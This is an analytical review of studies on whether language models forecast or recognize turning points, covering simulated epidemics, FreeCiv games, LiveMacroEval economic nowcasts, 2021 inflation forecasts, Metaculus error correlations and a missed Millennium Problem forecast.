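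The hyperinflation results suggest that recognizing an event isn't enough to improve a forecast. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to each economy at the time, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Yet naming the country did not improve the correlation. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize" through a currency reform, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. The models may have learned the history of these episodes without memorizing the price indices, in which case naming the country would not reveal the numbers.

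A model may also hold information that its stated forecast doesn't reflect. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to read a forecast from a model's internal activity. In three different models, the probes were much better calibrated than the stated forecasts. When the researchers changed the input, the probes predicted which way the forecast would move in 84% of cases. This is only indirect evidence about rapid growth, because a probe may partly learn to correct a model's usual bias. Someone would need to test whether a probe on Claude or Llama still predicts a reversal when the written forecast extends the growth.

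### Reasoning and human forecasters

Merrill and colleagues set the models' reasoning to its lowest level for the simulated epidemics and the real data. With more reasoning, the models might have taken into account that epidemics end. The strategy-game results are evidence against this. Among the 11 models that reasoned at their default settings, the correlation at the furthest date was even lower, at −0.56, though with so few models it was not quite significant.

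The researchers also reran 300 labeled measles series with three capable models and much more reasoning. At 16 weeks, the models' CRPS changed by −22 to +4, from starting values of 520 to 628. GPT-5.1's CRPS improved by about 44 at eight and 12 weeks, so more reasoning helped it at medium range. A rerun on all the measles data would be more convincing. None of these tests resembles a forecasting system that searches the news, which might have reported a coming lockdown.

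The study included no human forecasts of the same series, so it can't show whether capable models are worse than humans or make similar mistakes. The human teams that forecast COVID-19 also tended to extend a wave just as it was about to peak, but they knew what they were forecasting and could read the news. A fair comparison would give people the same 60 unlabeled numbers. The correlations also compare models only with each other, so a model could be the worst of the 29 and still beat the no-change forecast.

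### Newer models on a rebuilt benchmark

In November 2026, the same three researchers and a colleague published a larger version of ForecastBench-Sim. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which all score above 160 on the capability index. They continued each of eight FreeCiv games 1,000 times instead of once.

On 300 numerical questions about these games, more capable models did better. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.59 overall and positive at all five dates, the last 150 turns ahead. It was only +0.18 on the yes-or-no questions with uncertain answers. In May, more capable models had done better on the yes-or-no questions but not on the numerical ones. That pattern did not recur either.

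The main text of the November paper doesn't explain the change, but the two tests differ in several ways. The new numerical questions leave out treasuries, which had contributed most to the negative correlation in May. Most of them count things such as captured cities or completed wonders, which can't grow exponentially. The new panel also leaves out the weakest models, and the scores adjust for the typical range of each quantity. That adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because an adjusted version of the May scores still gave a correlation of −0.49 for the four quantities that often fall.

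Better models don't fully explain the change either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the numerical questions, 0.40 (lower is better), but Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.64, close to the average of 0.65. Kimi K2, a much less capable model, scored 0.47.

The new simulated epidemics gave a similar result. Each prompt included a description of the disease model, the population, the number of contacts and the transmission rate. More capable models tended to forecast new infections over the next 20 and 40 days better, with a correlation of +0.75. The correlation was still +0.67 when the prompt included the news that part of the population would be vaccinated the next day. It had been −0.62 in May, when the models were given only the numbers and forecast over much longer horizons. Several things changed between the two tests, but the most plausible explanation is that capable models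 do badly on epidemics mainly when they aren't given information that shows growth has a limit. In a real break, forecasters often have only some of that information.

The models still set their 75% quantiles too low in the new FreeCiv games, where outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded them in 56% of cases instead of the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues compared this with the measles data, where outcomes at 20 weeks exceeded the same quantile 82% of the time. All 28 models had this problem with measles. These results support the view that setting the upper quantiles too low is the most common failure, even though a few enormous overestimates dominated the May scores.

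In the new games, all 24 models beat a no-change forecast on the numerical questions, but that forecast is easy to beat on questions that count future events because it always predicts zero. No model beat a forecast based on how the same quantity had changed in the other games, which scored 0.07 compared with 0.40 for the best model (lower is better). That forecast had an advantage because it used thousands of continuations of other games, while the models read about only one game.

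A further experiment tested how models respond to news of a change. Each model gave a probability for some later event, then learned one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and answered again. When the fact was relevant, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but often by the wrong amount. When the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, 23 of the 24 models would have done better, on average, to keep their first answer. Misjudging the size of the revision is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use these models once a reversal has begun.

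The November study is the closest thing to a replication so far, and nobody outside the group appears to have published one. It did not repeat the May tests on unlabeled COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data with the newer models, so it is unknown whether those models show the original pattern on that data.

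## Do models miss turning points in real economic and political events?

Merrill and colleagues mostly gave their models past numbers without context, but an economist knows what the numbers describe and can read today's news. LiveMacroEval puts models in the economist's position and tests their economic estimates live, so no model can have memorized the answers.

### Estimating the economy before the official figures

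In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen US indicators, including GDP, inflation, unemployment and home sales. Each model gave a new estimate every hour, from the last week of the month in question until the official release. Economists call such an estimate a nowcast because it concerns a period that has just ended or is about to end. The main round covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

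The main comparison is the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists in the final week before each release. The researchers scored the models by how well their disagreements with this consensus predicted the stock market's reaction. For each release, they multiplied the model's predicted surprise (its estimate minus the consensus) by the usual effect of such a surprise on share prices. They then compared the result with the market's actual move, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it:

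score = (E₁ − E₂) / (E₁ + E₂)

where E₁ is the sum of squared errors for the consensus and E₂ the sum for the model. A model that copies the consensus gets exactly 0.

| Model | Score | Squared error compared with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 1% smaller |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 6% larger |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 6% larger |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 28% larger |

GPT-5 therefore tied with the economists, and three separate checks found no sign that the models were copying them. But the tie is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it looks, because share prices also move for reasons that no economic estimate could predict, and this noise enters both sums and pulls every score towards 0. In a later round, Zhao and colleagues also scored the models directly on the economic surprises. Claude with a simple prompt scored −0.080 on the market measure but −0.404 on the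 direct one, which means its squared error was more than twice that of the consensus. GPT-5 also fell behind in that round, scoring −0.118 and −0.267 on the same two measures, although the round covered only one month.

### Three sharp reversals

All four models did badly when a monthly series abruptly changed direction. Zhao and colleagues list the three clearest cases, given here as percentage changes from the month before:

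| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Economists' consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

The models stayed too close to the recent trend each time. (The paper's text says that they overestimated the fall in durable goods orders, but its figures show that they underestimated it.)

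The economists shared only one of these misses. They too expected industrial production to grow, and their error of 0.6 points was nearly as large as the models' average of 0.7. But they came within 0.2 points on durable goods and 0.3 on retail sales, where the models missed by averages of 1.6 and 1.2. The models made their final estimates just before each release, so older information doesn't explain their larger errors.

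Missing information may still explain part of the gap, because some of the economists work for banks and funds with private data. It is a less convincing explanation for retail sales, which jumped mainly because of gasoline, whose daily prices are public.

We can't tell from these three cases how often models miss reversals. Zhao and colleagues chose them after seeing both the outcomes and the errors, which partly explains why all four models erred in the same direction. The selection also makes the economists look better, because it would exclude a reversal that they missed and the models caught. Shortly before the release, every model beat the consensus for several other indicators, including payrolls and producer prices.

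The three reversals may not be structural breaks either. Aircraft orders can make durable goods orders swing from one month to the next, and a forecaster who smooths such a series will usually do better than one who follows every swing.

### The inflation jump of March 2026

A rise in energy prices provided a better test, because its effects were visible for weeks before the official inflation figure was published. Zhao and colleagues date the oil shock to 4 March. On 10 April, the government reported that annual inflation had risen from about 2.4% in February to 3.3% in March. Gasoline prices had risen 21.2% in one month.

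On the morning of 8 April, a government report showed that gasoline stocks had fallen more than expected, and that afternoon the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. According to the paper, GPT-5 raised its estimate from about 2.7% to about 3% within a few hours that day. Its last estimate before the actual figure was released was exactly right.

| Model | Median estimate, 2–7 April | Final estimate | Error |
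|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | −0.60 |

This looks like fast updating, but the cause is uncertain. Gasoline stocks had fallen by 1.59 million barrels, and analysts had expected a fall of 1.40 million. For that to justify the revision, GPT-5 would have had to raise its estimate of gasoline inflation by about ten percentage points, a large change for such a small surprise. Zhao and colleagues did not record what the models searched for, so GPT-5 may have found the price data that day for another reason.

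The revision also came late. Zhao and colleagues simulated bets on Polymarket, putting one dollar every hour on whichever answer matched a forecaster's current estimate. The Cleveland Fed, whose statistical model uses daily oil and gasoline prices, chose the correct answer of "2.8% or more" in all 128 bets on March inflation, but the total profit was only $1.70. The correct answer must therefore have cost about 99 cents on average, which means the crowd was already almost certain that inflation had jumped. GPT-5 lost $86.50 over the same 128 hours, so it chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

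The two Qwen models made opposite mistakes. Qwen3-80B kept its estimate between 2.6 and 2.7%, close to the inflation rate without food and energy, and never reacted to the shock. Its estimates had the smallest spread of the four models, so someone who treated low variation as a sign of confidence would have trusted it most. Qwen3-235B reacted on the day of the shock but applied it to the wrong month. It raised its estimate for February, although most of the February prices predated the shock, and lost nearly all its earlier profit.

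### Better scores from smaller departures

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a team of three agents would do better than a single agent with a simple prompt. In the team, one agent researched each indicator, a second checked the figures independently, and a third reconciled their findings. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Score against market moves | −0.080 | +0.020 |
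| Average size of predicted surprise | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Share of surprises in the right direction | 38% | 54% |

Actual surprises averaged 0.62 times the usual size of a surprise for each indicator. The single agent therefore disagreed with the economists too strongly, and usually in the wrong direction. The team disagreed cautiously and got the direction right slightly more than half the time. Its lead over the single agent was statistically significant on the direct measure of economic surprises but not on the market measure.

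Zhao and colleagues show exactly when disagreeing with the consensus pays off. Let κ be the size of a model's predicted surprises relative to what they are meant to predict, and φ the correlation between the two (calculated without subtracting the averages). The score is

(2κφ − κ²) / (2 + κ² − 2κφ)

which is positive only if κ is less than 2φ. The single agent's φ was −0.08, so it couldn't have beaten the consensus at any size of disagreement. The team had a κ of 0.10 and a φ of 0.25. The score is highest when κ equals φ, so the team would have done better still, at 0.032, by disagreeing two and a half times as strongly.

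Such caution could leave most of the error uncorrected at a structural break. If the consensus is wrong by 3 units and the team departs from it by its usual 0.26 in the right direction, it removes only 9% of the error. The team might depart further when it has strong evidence. There is weak evidence for this, because the team's larger departures tended to go with smaller errors, while the single agent's went with larger ones. But one month of ordinary releases is too little to show what either would do when most economists are badly wrong.

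### Older and younger economists in 2021

The US inflation surge of 2021 is a much bigger break than anything in the LiveMacroEval rounds, but it is covered in current models' training data. Stevanović tried to avoid this leakage by studying the difference between two forecasts from the same model.

He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the economic data that were available in January, April, July and October 2021. In some prompts, he asked the model to forecast as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. In others, the economist's career had begun in the mid-2000s. A third version described no career. He ran each combination of date and prompt five times per model, for a total of 120 forecasts.

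If the model's memory of 2021 raises both economists' forecasts by the same amount, it disappears when one forecast is subtracted from the other:

gap = (older + leakage) − (younger + leakage) = older − younger

The remaining gap should show the effect of experience alone. It was positive in every round, though small by October. In January, the older economist forecast average inflation of 3.87% for 2021, the younger one forecast 2.42%, and the version without a career forecast a figure in between. The actual figure was 6.93%.

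The two economists also read the same data differently. The older one treated rapid growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the younger one dismissed it because similar growth after 2008 had not led to inflation.

The subtraction works only if leakage adds the same number to both forecasts, which is doubtful. In the formula that Zhang and Stadie use, memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. The younger economist starts further from the outcome and so moves further, which shrinks the gap to

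(1 − w) × (honest older forecast − honest younger forecast).

If w were 0.5, leakage would have halved a true gap of 2.9 points to the 1.45 points that Stevanović found in January.

Leakage could also create a gap that would not otherwise exist. Articles about 2021 often mention the 1970s, so the older economist's career might lead the model to recall the surge. Suppose the model would forecast 2.42% for both economists without leakage, but the prompt makes it use its memory only for the older one. A w of 0.32 would then be enough to produce the whole January gap.

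Stevanović recognizes this danger but replies that textbooks discuss the 1970s regardless of what happened in 2021, that later articles also mention the younger economist's formative events, and that forecasts from prompts without a career always fell in the middle. We would also expect this last result if those prompts triggered an intermediate amount of recall.

His third reply is that the gap narrowed to 0.38 points by October, as it should if both economists were learning from new data, whereas the model's memory of 2021 stayed the same. But most of that narrowing is arithmetic. The forecasts are averages for the whole year, and by October both economists had the same official figures for nine of the twelve months. Only the remaining months could differ:

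| Data available in | Gap in the yearly average | Months left to forecast | Gap in those months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.45 | 12 | 1.45 |
| April | 1.70 | 9 | 2.3 |
| October | 0.38 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the months left to forecast, the gap was as large in October as in January. It shrank after April, but much less than the yearly averages suggest, so the narrowing is weak evidence that the leakage cancels out.

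The levels of the forecasts are more informative about turning points than the gap between them. In October, the older economist expected inflation to average 5.5% over the last three months of the year, and the younger one expected 4.0%. The actual average was 10.0%. The outcomes were almost certainly in the models' training data, and memorization should have raised both forecasts. Both were still far too low, so these models would probably have done no better without leakage.

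The experiment also shows how much a forecast can depend on which part of the past a prompt brings to mind.

### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

If different models fail on the same questions, averaging their forecasts helps little at a structural break. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models make the same errors, using 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered them in 2025 without searching the web. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work almost like a single forecaster.

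That conclusion is too strong, because the method produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasts. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters give random answers that have nothing to do with each other or with the outcomes. If each one's answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between their errors is

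0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 that of the forecasts. Two random guessers would therefore look more alike than these models did. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but this is informative only if someone calculated the human figures from similar yes-or-no questions.

The models may still share real mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which the shared outcomes can't explain.

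Spiro also compared models with people by topic. The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above the actual frequency of "yes". The human figures are for questions that resolved before November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

| Topic | Models | Metaculus crowd | Questions in the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | 20 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | 90 |
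| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | 34 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | 31 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | 16 |

The correlation between the two patterns is 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. This is possible, but the correlation is based on five topics and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). It falls to about 0.55 without the 16 technology questions. It was −0.28 for questions that resolved after ChatGPT's launch, and the change between the two periods could also easily be due to chance.

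The backtest is exposed to leakage as well. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models had answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence. That rule misses any question whose answer a model had only partly memorized. It also removes easy questions that the models could have answered without leakage. Excluding the flagged questions therefore doesn't leave a clean sample of leak-free forecasts.

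People who consult models could adopt the models' mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, the models' influence was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so some influence remains possible.

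### A surprise that both groups missed

Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Leakage can't have affected this forecast.

The forecast failed within months. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof by one of its internal systems that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and announced it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

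Even a well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts of 5% has a 64% chance of at least one such miss, so someone who looks back for a miss will usually find one. This miss does show that neither group had a reliable way to predict the event, but not whether their probabilities are generally too low or which group would do better at the next surprise.

Earlier forecasts also put the event much too far in the future. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. That forecast is harder to fault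 because we can infer little from it about any single year. These forecasts aren't independent evidence, because they all depend on how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

Whether a forecast counts as a miss also depends on the question's exact wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts a solution only if the AI works independently and its proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Under those rules, Alpöge's work with Claude would not count, and OpenAI's proof would not count until such a journal published it. Alexander treats the 5% question as a miss but doesn't give its wording.

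Forecasters in the summer could hardly have predicted this particular proof. OpenAI started training the successful system only in late August. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company set it to work on all six unsolved problems on 1 September, after rumors that two had been solved. Even people with access to the system were surprised. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

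They had better evidence about the general trend. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Hedging this way is sensible when a structural break may have happened, but it makes forecasts too low while the doubt lasts.

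### Foreseeing a turn and recognizing one

A forecaster can fail to foresee a turning point, or fail to recognize one that is already under way. LiveMacroEval tests only recognition. The models did not have to predict in February whether oil prices would jump in March. They estimated March inflation when the month was over or nearly over, so the unpredictability of the shock can't explain their errors in those estimates.

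The models varied widely in how soon their forecasts reflected the jump in inflation. Qwen3-235B's did by early April, GPT-5's and Claude's settled on it only in the last days before the release, and Qwen3-80B's never did. The prediction market and the Cleveland Fed showed the jump earlier than GPT-5 did, so the delay was avoidable. The forecasts for late 2021 show a similar weakness. With nine months of high inflation in the data, both imaginary economists still expected it to fade quickly.

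There is less evidence on foresight. In the January 2021 forecasts, even the older economist expected little more than half of the inflation that followed, although the surge was probably in the models' training data. The failed Millennium forecast is a cleaner case, but it is only one event. Models did foresee the Bank of Korea's July 2026 rate rise once they could search the news, but the bank had given strong hints beforehand.

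People also seem to have difficulty foreseeing turning points. The economists An and colleagues studied recognized most recessions under way but forecast few of them a year ahead. The models' record of recognizing turning points under way covers only a handful of months in one country, too few to compare with the economists' record.

These results provide little evidence about politics. Spiro's sample includes 109 questions on geopolitics, and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" on them by 7 percentage points on average. But an average of this kind combines outbreaks of war with routine diplomacy, so a model could overestimate the probability of most events and still give a low probability to an invasion that took place.
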